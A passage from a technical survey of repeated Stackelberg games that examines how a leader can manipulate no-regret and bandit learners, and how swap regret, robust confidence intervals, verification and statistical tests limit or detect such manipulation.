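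The threat of punishment doesn't work in a zero-sum game. The most a leader can earn from an honest commitment equals what it can guarantee itself against any opponent, so no punishment can push its payoff lower. The agreed payoff v then equals the punishment payoff u, and the patience condition fails for every discount factor below 1. This is a serious limitation, because Ahmadi and colleagues found in their random games that the gain from deception was much larger in zero-sum games than in others. A follower in a zero-sum game can still limit its losses by switching to a maximin strategy after an alarm, but the prospect of that switch won't deter the leader.

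A known end date also weakens the threat. In the last few dozen rounds, a leader can break its promise knowing that any punishment will come too late to matter. Test-then-Punish avoids this problem by assuming an infinite game. The mechanisms for platforms have a fixed number of rounds, and their allowances for noise already leave room for some cheating.

Permanent exclusion also hurts the learner. Kleine Buening and colleagues call the grim trigger "mutually destructive", since the platform loses an item that may be the best choice for some users. If it drops every item, it gets nothing for the rest of the game. They prove that the total loss, including losses from exclusions, is at most of order K²√(KT ln T) in every equilibrium when θ is known. If the unstated constant is 1, this expression comes to about 17,000 for five items and 10,000 rounds, although the platform can't lose more than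 10,000. They suspect that the K² factor is an artefact of the proof, and without it the figure would be about 680.

The usual reply is that an effective threat does the platform little harm, because sellers behave and the platform rarely has to carry it out. In the simulations, UCB-S initially did worse than ordinary UCB because the sellers started with extreme clickbait, so the platform dropped their items and had to recommend at random. Once the sellers had learned to avoid exclusion, its losses fell well below those of UCB.

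This reply assumes that sellers understand the rule and have time to adapt. The simulated sellers had 20 full games to learn, and all of them returned after being excluded. A platform that meets each seller only once would bear the losses from exclusions without getting the later improvement. The theorems also assume a fixed set of sellers, so they don't cover a seller who returns under a new name after being excluded.

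## The case for learners that need no detector

The threats in the last section don't deter every leader. A designer can do without threats and tests by choosing a learning rule that leaves the leader little to gain from manipulation. The leader can then change its play freely, and nobody has to decide whether a change was meant to manipulate the learner.

An ordinary no-regret guarantee isn't strict enough for this in general. The theory relies on a stronger measure called swap regret.

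### Regret and swap regret in a small game

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) uses a game with three follower actions to show the difference. This version sets one small payoff to 0.1 and again lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Mid | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Leader: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

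The leader gains only when it plays Bottom and the follower plays Right. But if a committed leader plays Bottom more than half the time, the follower prefers Mid. If the leader plays Bottom exactly half the time, its payoffs of 2 and −2 against Right average to 0, so the Stackelberg value V is 0.

Suppose the game lasts 2,000 rounds and the follower sees what every action would have paid. It always plays the action with the highest total so far. The leader plays Top for 1,000 rounds, which brings the totals to 100 for Left, −1,000 for Mid and 0 for Right. The leader then plays Bottom for the rest of the game. After 100 of those rounds, Left's total has fallen to 0 and the follower moves to Right. Mid now pays 1 per round, but its total doesn't catch up until the last round. The follower therefore plays Right for 900 rounds, and the leader earns 1,800, or 0.9 per round over the whole game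 (calculated, like the other figures for this game). The follower can't detect the manipulation from the rewards it receives during those 900 rounds, because Right pays 0 whatever the leader does.

Write b_t for the follower's action in round t and r_{j,t} for what action j would have paid. The two measures are

$$\text{regret}=\max_j\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{j,t}-r_{b_t,t}\right),\qquad \text{swap regret}=\max_{\pi}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(r_{\pi(b_t),t}-r_{b_t,t}\right),$$

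where π assigns a substitute to each action. Regret compares the follower with a player who uses one action throughout. Swap regret lets the substitute depend on what the follower played.

The follower earned 0 in total, and no single action played in every round would have earned more, so its regret is 0. But it would have earned 900 more by playing Mid in the 900 rounds where it played Right, so its swap regret is 900.

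The leader's strategy works against every learner that rarely plays an action whose total reward is well below the best action's. Deng and colleagues call such learners mean-based, and the class includes common versions of EXP3.

### Why low swap regret limits the leader

Deng and colleagues prove that a leader facing a learner with vanishing swap regret per round earns at most V per round, plus a term that also vanishes. The proof groups the rounds by the follower's action. In the rounds where the follower played Right, for example, the frequencies of the leader's moves form a mixture. If Right is a best response to that mixture, the leader's average payoff in those rounds is at most V, because V is the most it can get from any mixture to which the follower best-responds. If it is not, the follower would have gained by replacing Right with another action in those rounds, and that gain counts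 towards its swap regret. A learner with low swap regret therefore can't make many costly mistakes of this kind.

The original proof divides by the smallest such gain, which could itself shrink as the game gets longer. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a version that avoids the problem. Let β_b be the share of rounds in which the follower plays action b, and ρ_b what it would have gained per round from the best substitute in those rounds. For every game, there is a constant C such that an error of ρ_b by the follower is worth at most Cρ_b to the leader. The leader's average payoff is then at most

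$$\sum_b\beta_b\,(V+C\rho_b)=V+C\,r,$$

where r is the swap regret per round. In the small game C is 2 and r is 0.45, so the limit is 0.9, exactly what the leader earned.

The leader can also guarantee itself almost V against any no-regret learner if none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated (never better than some mixture of the others). It does this by playing the Stackelberg mixture, adjusted slightly to break the tie, as the honest leader did earlier by playing Top 11% of the time. V is at least the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium. A learner with low swap regret therefore stops the leader from profiting by changing its play, but the leader keeps the ordinary advantage of commitment.

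### Two actions, and the EXP3 result

When the follower has only two actions, a bound on ordinary regret is enough because it also bounds swap regret. The follower can swap the first action for the second, the second for the first, or both. The gain from doing both is the sum of the gains from the two single swaps, and neither of those can exceed the regret. Swap regret is therefore at most twice regret, and if the per-round average of either goes to zero, so does the other.

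This theorem applies to the two-by-two honeypot game, where the argument is short enough to do by hand. Let N be the number of rounds in which the follower plays Left, and G the number of those in which the leader plays Bottom. The leader earns 1 in exactly those G rounds, so G is also its total payoff. If the follower had played Right throughout, it would have gained 0.10 in each of the G rounds and lost 1 in each of the other N − G. Its net gain can't exceed its regret R, so

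$$0.1\,G-(N-G)\le R,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad G\le\frac{T+R}{1.1}.$$

With no regret and 200,000 rounds, the limit is about 181,818, the Stackelberg ceiling.

Against EXP3, the leader earned 172,436, or 95% of the ceiling, while the comparison leader earned 89,671, or 49%. The difference is the gain of 82,765 that Kocabay and colleagues report. It doesn't imply a severe failure of EXP3, because the leader's total stayed below the ceiling. As with UCB1, the gain comes from breaking the tie between Left and Right, which the theorem doesn't rule out.

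Hartline quotes a regret bound for EXP3 with standard tuning, which comes to about 1,385 in a game of this size. The inequality above then implies that no leader could expect more than about 183,100, whatever honeypots it set.

The experiment also can't show how vulnerable EXP3 is in larger games, because with two follower actions, no leader can earn a lasting profit above V per round against any no-regret learner. In the three-action game, the theorem of Deng and colleagues predicts that a mean-based version of EXP3 would lose badly.

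### How to build a learner with low swap regret

Blum and Mansour found a way to turn ordinary no-regret learners into one with low swap regret, which Hartline sets out step by step. The designer runs one copy of the ordinary learner for each action. In every round, each copy recommends a mixture of actions. The combined learner looks for probabilities α that stay the same when it first picks a copy according to α and then picks an action from that copy's mixture:

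$$\alpha_j=\sum_i\alpha_i\,A_{ij},$$

where A_{ij} is the probability that copy i recommends for action j. It plays according to α, then gives each copy the payoffs of all actions, multiplied by the probability of choosing that copy. The copy for Right therefore learns mainly from rounds in which the learner was likely to play Right, and its regret measures how much the learner would gain by replacing Right.

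In the three-action game, the copy for Right has almost no history when the learner first turns to Right. Mid now yields 1 and Right yields 0, so the copy immediately recommends Mid. The thousand earlier rounds of Top, which kept Mid's total low for the mean-based learner, have little influence on this copy. The leader then loses 2 whenever the follower plays Mid.

With k actions and payoffs that vary by at most h, this method can bring swap regret per round below 2h√(k ln k / T) after T rounds. For the three-action game, that bound is about 0.16 after 2,000 rounds. Since C is 2, the leader can gain at most twice that, or 0.32 per round, instead of 0.9. After 200,000 rounds, the leader's limit is about 0.03. A follower that sees only its own rewards can use a variant that estimates the payoffs it doesn't see, though it learns more slowly.

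### When a learner has too much swap regret

Mansour, Mohri and colleagues (2022) prove the converse in *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games*. If a learner has swap regret R on some sequence of rewards, there is a game in which a leader earns TV + R/2 against it.

The game has one leader action for each round of that sequence. When the leader plays its t-th action, each of the follower's actions has the same payoff as in round t, and the leader receives half of what the follower would have gained from the best swap. By playing its actions in order, the leader recreates the original sequence and receives half the swap regret. A leader that plays a fixed mixture can't get more than 0, because a best-responding follower has nothing to gain from a swap. A further step reduces the number of leader actions to 2^N, where N is the number of follower actions, however long the game lasts.

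The small game has the same structure. When the follower plays Right, the leader's payoffs of −2 and 2 are twice what the follower would gain by switching to Mid.

Together, the two theorems make swap regret the right general measure of resistance to manipulation in ordinary matrix games. Low swap regret may still be more than a designer needs for one particular game, since the converse only shows that the learner does badly in some game. In a zero-sum game, for example, ordinary no-regret is enough. The proof also assumes that the learner sees the payoff each action would have given and chooses its probabilities by a fixed rule.

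### Slow convergence and private information

The theorem is of little use for short games, because C can be very large. In an example of Hartline's, if the leader plays Top, the leader earns 1 when the follower plays Left, and the follower earns ε when the follower plays Right. All other payoffs are 0. V is 0, because the follower prefers Right whenever the leader plays Top with any positive probability. But a follower that tolerates a loss of r per round, with r no larger than ε, can let the leader earn r/ε per round, so C is 1/ε.

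Suppose ε is 0.01 and the follower uses exponential weights, a no-regret rule that raises the probability of an action as its total reward grows. With the standard tuning for 200,000 rounds and payoffs between 0 and 1, a leader who plays Top in every round earns about 36,000, while the follower loses only about 360 (both calculated). The leader's play never changes, so it hasn't manipulated anything. The follower learns slowly because so little is at stake for it.

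Low swap regret is also not enough in some games with private information. In a Bayesian game, the follower knows something that the leader doesn't, such as how much it values an item for sale. Mansour and colleagues call this information the context. They give an example in which the follower runs a separate low-swap-regret learner for each context, and the leader still earns more than the Stackelberg value by an amount proportional to T.

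Polytope swap regret treats a complete plan, which assigns an action to every context, as a single choice. When a learner randomises separately in each context, its behaviour is usually consistent with many different mixtures of complete plans. Polytope swap regret measures how much the learner could have gained by replacing each plan in a mixture with another, using the mixture that makes this gain smallest. If the average regret per round approaches zero, so does the leader's extra profit per round.

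The number of plans grows quickly, reaching about 9.8 million with five actions and ten contexts, and both the running time and the regret bound of the general algorithm grow with that number. Mansour and colleagues left open whether low polytope swap regret is necessary as well as sufficient. Hartline reports, citing work from 2025, that games with several moves in sequence also need stronger conditions than low swap regret.

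### Randomness in the learner's scores

A designer might also hope that noise protects the learner by making it harder to steer. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) test this idea for zero-sum games in *Noise Shapes the Surplus*. An earlier analysis of these games found that a leader can collect a surplus of order √T above TV against noise-free learners. The learner in the new paper belongs to the same follow-the-regularized-leader family, but it acts on payoff totals with random errors, and its step size η_t shrinks over time. The leader knows the payoffs and the learner's rule but never sees the errors.

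These learners do well against a leader who never changes its mixed strategy. Such a leader earns at most a constant surplus, however long the game lasts, if the noise and step sizes meet certain conditions. A leader who adapts its play to the learner can earn more in two ways.

The first uses the fact that several of the learner's actions are often equally good against the leader's safest mixture, which guarantees the leader V. The learner's penalty term and the noise then determine which of these actions the learner favours. If the leader can predict the learner's average choice and has a strategy that profits from it, the leader can shift slightly towards that strategy and earn a surplus of at least order 1/η_T.

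If the leader can't exploit the average result, or can't estimate it well enough, it can alternate between small deviations on either side of its safest mixture. The learner's repeated adjustments then give the leader a surplus at least on the order of the sum of the step sizes. This method requires the learner to keep reacting to small changes. When errors accumulate and the step size shrinks more slowly than 1/√t, the learner may settle on nearly a single action, which can make the method less effective.

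With the usual step size, proportional to 1/√t, both methods give the leader a surplus of order √T under the paper's conditions, the same order as without noise. For a game of 200,000 rounds, √T is about 450, though the theorems don't specify the constant factors. Noise therefore doesn't remove the leader's advantage, but in a zero-sum game the advantage per round still shrinks to zero as the game gets longer.

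### Wider intervals against false rewards

Researchers who study reward poisoning have also designed learners that tolerate interference without detecting it. One method widens the confidence interval around each action's average reward to allow for a limited amount of false data.

Niss and Tewari (2019), in *What You See May Not Be What You Get*, do this for a learner whose feedback comes partly from careless survey respondents. They assume that at most a share ε of the rewards for any action is false at any time, while the false values themselves can be anything. The learner drops the largest and smallest share α of an action's rewards, where α is at least ε, and averages the rest. With high probability, this average after n rewards differs from the true mean by at most

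$$\frac{\sigma}{1-2\alpha}\left(\sqrt{\frac{4\ln t}{n}}+4\alpha\sqrt{6\ln t}\right).$$

The first term shrinks as the learner collects more rewards, but the second doesn't, because the share of false rewards may never fall. With α = 0.05, σ = 0.1 and t = 10,000, the second term contributes about 0.17. With σ = 0.5, it contributes about 0.83, which makes the interval too wide to be useful for rewards between 0 and 1. Niss and Tewari prove that a UCB rule with these intervals has regret of order √(KT ln T) for K actions if the share of false rewards is small enough. In some of their simulations, the rule did better than UCB1 and EXP3 even when that share exceeded the assumed limit.

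A honeypot breaks the assumption from the start. If the trap rewards count as Left's true value, every reward the follower received from Left before the switch is false. When the undefended follower escapes 3,526 rounds after the switch, honeypot rewards still make up 22% of all the rewards it has received from Left.

Another version limits the total false reward instead of the share. A total of C can shift the average of n rewards by at most C/n, so a learner that knows C can widen each interval by that much. Kocabay and colleagues suggest corruption-robust intervals as a defence against honeypots, but they didn't simulate them. A calculation for their 1,000-play honeypot suggests this version would work badly. C would be about 550, and the allowance for a rarely tried action would be so large that the follower would play Right about 355 times during the honeypot, giving up a reward of 1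 each time. The allowance would also keep Left's index high after the switch, so the follower would still play Left in about two thirds of the first 3,000 trap rounds.

### Paying to verify rewards

A learner can also pay to see some of the true rewards. Rangi and colleagues show that a number of verifications of order log T is necessary as well as sufficient to restore the normal logarithmic regret against any poisoner. Their simplest method, Secure-ETC, verifies every reward until it has identified the best action with probability at least 1 − 1/T, then plays that action for the rest of the game. Poisoning can't affect the second phase because the learner has stopped learning. The expected number of verifications is at most of order

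$$\sum_{i}\frac{\ln T}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where the sum runs over the inferior actions and Δ_i is how far action i falls short of the best. For one inferior action with a gap of 0.1 and a game of 200,000 rounds, this expression is about 1,220, before a constant factor.

A fixed budget of B verifications gives weaker protection. If the poisoner can make unlimited changes, regret can be at least of order T√(K/B). If the total change is at most C, another method limits regret to roughly the smaller of C and T/√B, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions. That method requires the poisoner to act before seeing which action the learner chose.

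Verification can't detect manipulation through legal play, because every reward is already real. Secure-ETC would make the honeypot more profitable for the leader. The leader could play Top while the learner verified its rewards, and every check would confirm that Left yields 1 and Right yields 0. The learner would then commit to Left for good, and the leader could play Bottom until the end. With a short verification phase, the leader would earn nearly 200,000, compared with a maximum of about 181,818 from honest play. A learner that stops learning after a verified sample is safe from later poisoning, but it also can't respond to a trap.

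### Options that inflate their own rewards

Ordinary learners need no extra defence when each option can only make itself look better. Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, consider restaurants that offer discounts to get better ratings and more recommendations. Option i can change its own rewards by a total of at most B_i and can't change any other option's. For a version of UCB, they show that the platform's expected regret in true rewards is at most a sum with one term for each inferior option. That term is 1 + 3Δ_i plus the larger of 3B_i and 81σ² ln T / Δ_i, where Δ_i is again the gap to the best option.

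With one inferior option, a gap of 0.1, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 76 for any budget up to about 25. A budget of 100 raises it to about 301. Feng and colleagues prove bounds of the same order for ε-greedy and for Thompson sampling, which chooses each action with the probability that it is the best. They show that the bounds can't be improved by more than a constant factor. Against UCB, an option does best by spending its whole budget the first time the platform chooses it.

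The damage stays proportional to the budget because the learner corrects this kind of error by playing the inflated option. After n plays, a budget of B_i raises the option's average by at most B_i/n. Once this increase is well below the gap between the option's true average and the best option's, it no longer makes up for the option's lower quality. A poisoner can also lower the best option's rewards, so it needs a total change of only about log T to ruin the same learner. The learner then rarely plays the best option and gets few chances to correct its average.

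In the honeypot game, the leader's move Top both raises the reward for Left to 1 and lowers the reward for Right to 0, so the theorem for self-inflating options doesn't apply. Most of the lock-in comes from the lowered reward. If the reward for Right had stayed at 0.55 and the leader could only have inflated the reward for Left, the follower would, by calculation, have gone back to Right after about 190 trap rounds instead of 3,526.

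## Whether a careful manipulator can stay hidden

The learners in the last section limit how much a manipulator can gain, even if nobody notices the manipulation. A designer who keeps an ordinary learner such as UCB1 has to detect manipulation, and each test so far misses either a short honeypot, a very small change, or a shortfall offset by earlier generosity. A sceptic would say that no designer can close all these gaps, because a leader who knows the test can always find a way to evade it. Defenders of testing can reply that a learner that measures the right quantity will detect a lasting profit, even though the leader may hide the change in its play.

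### Why no record proves manipulation

If an honest leader would sometimes play Top and sometimes Bottom, any sequence of the two moves could have come from honest play. Capitaine and colleagues note that a move proves a deviation only if the player had promised never to make it. Otherwise, a test can show only that the record would be unlikely under honest play. They also cite a standard result in statistics that, without some restriction on how a player might deviate, there is generally no test that detects every deviation well. A test's result depends only on the statistic it computes, so a leader can keep that statistic at a normal value and look for profit in ways it doesn't measure.

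In the limiting case, a manipulation leaves the distribution of the learner's observations unchanged. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Illusory Attacks* that no test can then do better than random guessing.

Their attacker falsifies what an agent observes, and the agent has no reliable reward signal to check against. A leader who plays legally can hide less, because the follower observes its own rewards. If the record of actions and rewards has the same distribution as under honest play, so does the follower's total reward. But the follower can still miss an opportunity without knowing it. In the earlier game with the actions Left, Mid and Right, a follower that plays only Right always receives 0, so it can't tell from its own rewards when Mid has become the better choice.

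### A leader that matches the honest frequencies exactly

Ahmadi and colleagues give an example in which the leader profits even though the follower sees all the leader's moves. The example is their matching game from the first section, where the follower wins 1 from the leader if it matches the leader's move and loses 1 if it doesn't. The follower can also take a third option that is worth almost nothing. Each action's score is what it would have earned against the leader's past moves. The follower plays the action with the highest score and breaks ties in favour of a.

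The honest half-and-half mixture earns the leader 0. Alternating between b and a does better:

| Round | Scores of a and b before the round | Follower plays | Leader plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0 | a | b | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1, 1 | b | a | 1 | −1 |
| 3 | 0, 0 | third option | b | 0 | about 0 |
| 4 | −1, 1 | b | a | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | 0, 0 | third option | b | 0 | about 0 |
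| 6 | −1, 1 | b | a | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows repeat for the rest of the game. After 1,000 rounds, the leader has earned 501, and the follower has lost all 500 times it played b.

The homogeneity and change-point tests never raise an alarm, because each action has given the same reward every time the follower played it. A test of the leader's frequencies also detects nothing, since the leader plays each move exactly half the time in every batch of even length. The alternation even moves the Test-then-Punish statistic, which checks the leader's moves after every round, away from its alarm threshold of 40. By calculation, the statistic falls from 1 to about 0.04 after 1,000 rounds, the lowest value that any sequence of 1,000 moves could give.

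The follower could look for patterns instead. An honest leader would alternate for ten moves only about 0.2% of the time. But a manipulative leader could toss a coin for the first move of each pair and then play the opposite move. The follower would still choose the wrong action in the second round of every pair, and the leader would still earn half a point per round. A test that compared the two moves within each pair would detect this pattern, but the leader could then look for another one. The sceptic's case is strongest here, because the designer has to choose the test before knowing which pattern to look for.

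### When matching frequencies are enough

Test-then-Punish can rely on frequencies in its batch version because the other players keep to fixed mixtures until the punishment starts. Suppose a player makes the moves a₁, …, a_L in a batch while the others play the fixed mixture w. Its average payoff is

$$\frac1L\sum_{t=1}^{L}u(a_t,w)=\sum_a \hat w(a)\,u(a,w),$$

where ŵ(a) is the share of rounds in which it played a. The order of the moves has dropped out. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the shares differ from the promised ones by a total of less than δ, the player's gain is also less than δ. Capitaine and colleagues add a term of 3(1 − D^L), where D is the discount factor, because a player who discounts the future can gain a little by making its most profitable moves early in the batch.

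The order of moves matters again when the follower is a learner, because its next action depends on the moves so far. The leader's payoff depends on how often each of its moves coincides with each of the follower's actions. If the follower in the matching game had chosen between b and the third option at random, with equal probability, alternating would have earned the leader nothing on average. Alternating earns half a point per round only because the leader knows which action comes next.

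A better frequency test would therefore look at the leader's moves separately for each follower action. The leader plays action a in half of all rounds, but it plays a in every round where the follower plays b. If the leader's frequencies matched the honest mixture for each follower action, the leader would earn no more than the honest mixture would have earned against the same follower actions.

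### What the follower expected and what it received

The follower in the matching game could notice the problem by comparing its estimates with its rewards, without studying the leader's moves. Whenever it chooses b, it estimates a reward slightly above 0 but receives −1. Over 1,000 rounds, those estimates add up to about 4 and the rewards to −500 (calculated). By round 10, the follower has already lost all five of its plays of b, which would happen about 3% of the time against an honest leader.

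This follower is vulnerable because it ignores the rewards it received when it played b. UCB1 estimates b's value only from those rewards, so it would soon stop playing b. Comparing expected and received rewards takes little computation and would stop this particular leader's manipulation.

It doesn't stop every leader, however. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, the follower could see Left's reward fall for 100 rounds after the leader's switch. Once it moved to Right, it expected 0 and received 0, so it no longer had a gap to detect during the 900 rounds in which the leader profited.

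### Why lasting profit requires swap regret

Both examples leave the follower with high swap regret, and the theorem of Deng and colleagues from the last section implies that this is no coincidence. In its sharper form, it limits the leader's average payoff to V + Cr, where V is the Stackelberg value, r is the follower's swap regret per round and C depends on the game. If the leader earns V + g per round, then

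$$r\;\ge\;\frac{g}{C}.$$

The follower must therefore have earned at least g/C less per round than it would have with the best substitutes for its actions. This holds for any pattern of moves by the leader, so the designer doesn't have to guess which one the leader used.

A learner that sees the reward every action would have given can track its swap regret with a small table. For each action it plays and each possible substitute, it adds up how much more reward the substitute would have given in the rounds where it played that action. Swap regret is the sum of the largest totals for each action played. After ten rounds of the matching game, the follower would have gained 10 by replacing b with a, 2 by replacing its one play of a with b, and 4 by replacing the third option with b, so its swap regret is 16.

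In the long run this comes to 1.5 per round. C is 1/2 in this game, so the leader's gain of 0.5 per round requires swap regret of at least 1 per round. The leader that tosses a coin for the first move of each pair brings the figure down to exactly 1, because its moves are then random when the follower takes the third option. It avoids the pattern test, but it can't push swap regret any lower without giving up profit. (All figures in this subsection are calculated.)

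Ordinary regret isn't a safe substitute for swap regret. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, ordinary regret is 0 while swap regret is 0.45 per round. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, prove that manipulation can occur even when both sides' ordinary regret vanishes. In their example, one seller leads another seller's pricing algorithm into charging more than the equilibrium price in a constant share of rounds. Both sellers' ordinary regret per round shrinks to zero, so a regulator who measured only ordinary regret would clear them both. They also show that the two sellers can't both have vanishing swap regret while keeping prices above the competitive level.

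The sceptic is still partly right. The theorem concerns profit above V, so it does not apply to a leader who manipulates the follower but ends up with less than V, as in the published honeypot experiments. The signal can also be weak when C is large. In the earlier example where little was at stake for the follower, the leader gained about 0.18 per round while the follower lost only about 0.0018.

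### Measuring swap regret from received rewards alone

Most bandit learners don't see the rewards their other actions would have earned, so they have to estimate them. *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026) shows how a learner can do this as part of a compliance test. In the paper's setting, several sellers follow an agreed learning protocol on a marketplace whose owner may try to manipulate them. Each seller sees the owner's move and its own reward, and tests whether the other sellers are still following the protocol.

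To explore, the learner plays a random action with probability γ = T^(−1/4) in each round of a T-round game, and otherwise follows its usual rule. After receiving a reward, it divides that reward by the probability with which it chose the action, and records 0 for every other action. In a game of 200,000 rounds with three actions, γ is about 4.7%, so an action that the usual rule never picks still has about a 1.6% chance of being played. If that action gives a reward of 1, the learner records about 63 when it plays the action and 0 otherwise. These entries are correct on average but vary a lot.

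From these estimates, the learner calculates how much each possible swap would have gained and compares the result with the gain it would expect if the others were complying. It raises an alarm after s rounds if the total difference for any swap exceeds

$$\left(\frac{k}{\gamma}+2\right)\sqrt{2s\,\ln\frac{6TK}{\alpha}},$$

where k is its number of actions and K is the number of possible swaps, added up over all the learners. The probability of a false alarm is at most α/3. After an alarm, the learner switches permanently to a rule that guarantees low swap regret from its own rewards alone.

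A lone follower facing a single leader can use only part of the test. It may not know its payoff table or see the leader's moves, so it can't calculate the expected gain. It can still calculate the estimated gain and use the same margin to decide whether its swap regret is clearly above zero. The estimate can be correct even if the leader knows the follower's probabilities, but only if the leader chooses its move before seeing which action the follower has drawn.

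This margin is very wide. With three actions, 200,000 rounds and a false-alarm probability of 5%, swap regret building up at 1.5 per round, as in the matching game, would set off the alarm after about 73,000 rounds. At 0.45 per round, the game would have to last about four million rounds before the alarm went off. Much of the margin comes from the proof, which treats every estimate as if it could be as wrong as the largest possible one. A standard bound that uses the variance of the estimates would cut the two delays to about 1,600 and 14,000 rounds in the 200,000-round game. These figures are calculated, and nobody has reported running such a test against a manipulative leader.

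The random exploration also has a drawback, which is that it makes the follower take actions it would not otherwise have chosen. At this rate, the follower explores in about 9,500 of the 200,000 rounds and takes such an action in about two thirds of those.

The method couldn't work unchanged for UCB1, because UCB1 never chooses at random. Hartline and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can reliably estimate swap regret from every possible record if some actions may have zero probability. An earlier version of their audit, in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), required sellers to give every price a nonzero probability in every round. The newer version accepts missing data, but a seller passes only if its regret would be low under every outcome consistent with the record.

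Their audit also needs a lot of data. With three possible prices, each at most 1 and each with a probability of at least 10%, their formula requires about 1.3 million rounds to distinguish a regret of 0.1 per round from 0.2 with 95% confidence. Halving both regret levels quadruples that number. Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that the audit is better suited to online markets with very frequent sales than to other settings.

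Another difficulty for an outside monitor is that it has to know what the rewards are worth to the learner. In a simulation by Hartline and colleagues, two sellers' algorithms settled on prices above the competitive level. One seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 per round at its true cost of 0.1. If the auditor allowed for costs up to 0.3, the estimate fell to about 0.003, which would have passed a threshold of 0.006. A learner that tracks its own swap regret avoids this problem if the designer has specified its rewards correctly.

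### When there are several learners

A leader can manipulate a group of learners while each learner's swap regret stays low. Collina and colleagues give an example with two learners, who each choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 for matching the leader. The leader earns 1 when the two learners choose differently. Both learners use the method of Blum and Mansour, which guarantees low swap regret.

If the leader alternates between 0 and 1, both learners stay close to choosing at random, so they disagree about half the time. If the leader tosses a coin each round, one move will by chance have been played more often than the other for long stretches. Both learners then lean towards that move and disagree less often. Collina and colleagues prove that alternating gives the leader a lasting advantage over every fixed mixture. In long games this advantage is provably at least about 0.00001 per round, and by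 an approximate calculation it is near 0.014.

Monitoring either learner's swap regret would not reveal the manipulation, because neither learner could have done much better by replacing its own actions. The leader gains from the relationship between the two learners' choices. Collina and colleagues construct protocols that prevent this, but the learners have to coordinate in advance and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round. They also prove that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no polynomial-time method can give the same protection in all games.

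### How much a small hidden shift can cost

With a single learner, the leader can also stay hidden by changing its play only slightly. Suppose the follower has a long record of steady rewards for the action it normally plays. The leader then lowers that action's average reward by Δ and keeps it there. The follower loses Δ per round compared with before, and a change-point test needs a number of rewards proportional to ln T/Δ² to detect the fall. The loss before the alarm is therefore proportional to ln T/Δ. If the fall is too small for the test to detect before the game ends, the loss is at most ΔT. Together,

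$$\text{hidden loss}\;\le\;\min\left(\Delta T,\ \frac{B\ln T}{\Delta}\right)\;\le\;\sqrt{B\,T\ln T},$$

where B is a constant that depends on the noise and the test. The two quantities inside the minimum are equal when Δ is √(B ln T/T), which is the most damaging size for the leader to choose.

The table gives estimates for a fall halfway through a game of 200,000 rounds. They use the earlier likelihood-ratio test with σ = 0.5 and a 2.5% false-alarm probability for this action, and again assume that observed averages equal their expected values.

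| Fall in average reward | Rounds before the alarm | Total loss before the alarm or the end |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 37 | 20 |
| 0.1 | about 1,120 | about 112 |
| 0.02 | about 39,000 | about 790 |
| 0.015 | no alarm | 1,500 |
| 0.005 | no alarm | 500 |

The worst-case loss is about 1,500, or 0.015 per round over the second half of the game. A leader can therefore do some damage that this test will never detect, but in a long game the damage per round is very small.

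The estimate assumes that the leader makes only one change, and makes it after the follower has collected at least as many rewards as it will collect afterwards. With a shorter record, the test can't estimate the old average well enough, which is why it missed short honeypots. The estimate also assumes that the change affects an action the follower is playing. If an action it has neglected becomes much better, the follower may lose far more before it finds out. Finally, the follower has to respond sensibly to the alarm.

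The limit applies to the follower's loss, and the leader's profit can be larger. In the two-by-two game, the leader can lower Left's reward by 0.015 by playing Top about 2.7 percentage points less often. If the follower stayed with Left, over 100,000 rounds the leader would gain about 2,700 and the follower would lose 1,500.

The √(T ln T) figure also comes from ordinary change detection, and the published guarantee for a leader who has promised a mixture is weaker. Capitaine and colleagues bound the expected time their round-by-round test takes to detect a player whose mixture is wrong by ε from the start. Their bound has terms proportional to 1/ε² and 1/ε⁵. By the same reasoning as above, the 1/ε⁵ term would allow a hidden gain of order T^(4/5), or about 17,000 in a 200,000-round game if the constant is 1. The estimates for change-point tests suggest that this term overstates the delay,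 but no one has proved this for the test Capitaine and colleagues use.

Repeated changes raise the limit further. If the leader makes N equally spaced changes and the follower has enough data to test for each one, the same calculation gives a total loss of order √(NT ln T). If the leader changes its play every round, as in the matching game, this exceeds T and the bound is uninformative.

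## What an alarm costs, and whether the learner was harmed

An alarm doesn't show that the counterpart meant to mislead anyone, or that the learner ended up worse off. A designer deciding how to respond has to judge both from other evidence.

### Honest players who are still learning

A counterpart that is also learning changes its play over time, which changes the follower's rewards. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) studies pairs of learners such as a recommender system and its user. The leader moves first, the follower sees the move and responds, and each player sees only its own noisy reward. Neither tries to mislead the other, but the follower's early experiments still distort what the leader learns. If both players use explore-then-commit, trying every action for a while and then permanently keeping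 the one that seemed best, at least one of them can lose an amount proportional to the length of the game. This holds even by a standard that forgives small mistakes by the other player.

Honest mistakes can change rewards as much as a trap does. In one of the paper's games, the follower is almost indifferent between two responses, but the leader gets 0.6 from one and 0.2 from the other. A follower that hasn't yet learned which response is better for itself can cut the leader's reward by two thirds.

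The same thing can happen to the follower in the two-by-two honeypot game. An honest leader who doesn't know the payoffs might use explore-then-commit, trying Top for about 1,000 rounds and earning nothing while the follower settles on Left. It then tries Bottom for 1,000 rounds. The follower stays on Left, so the leader earns 1 every time and commits to Bottom. Round by round, this game is identical to the published run in which a manipulative leader sets a honeypot and never leaves the trap, so no test of the moves and rewards could tell the two leaders apart.

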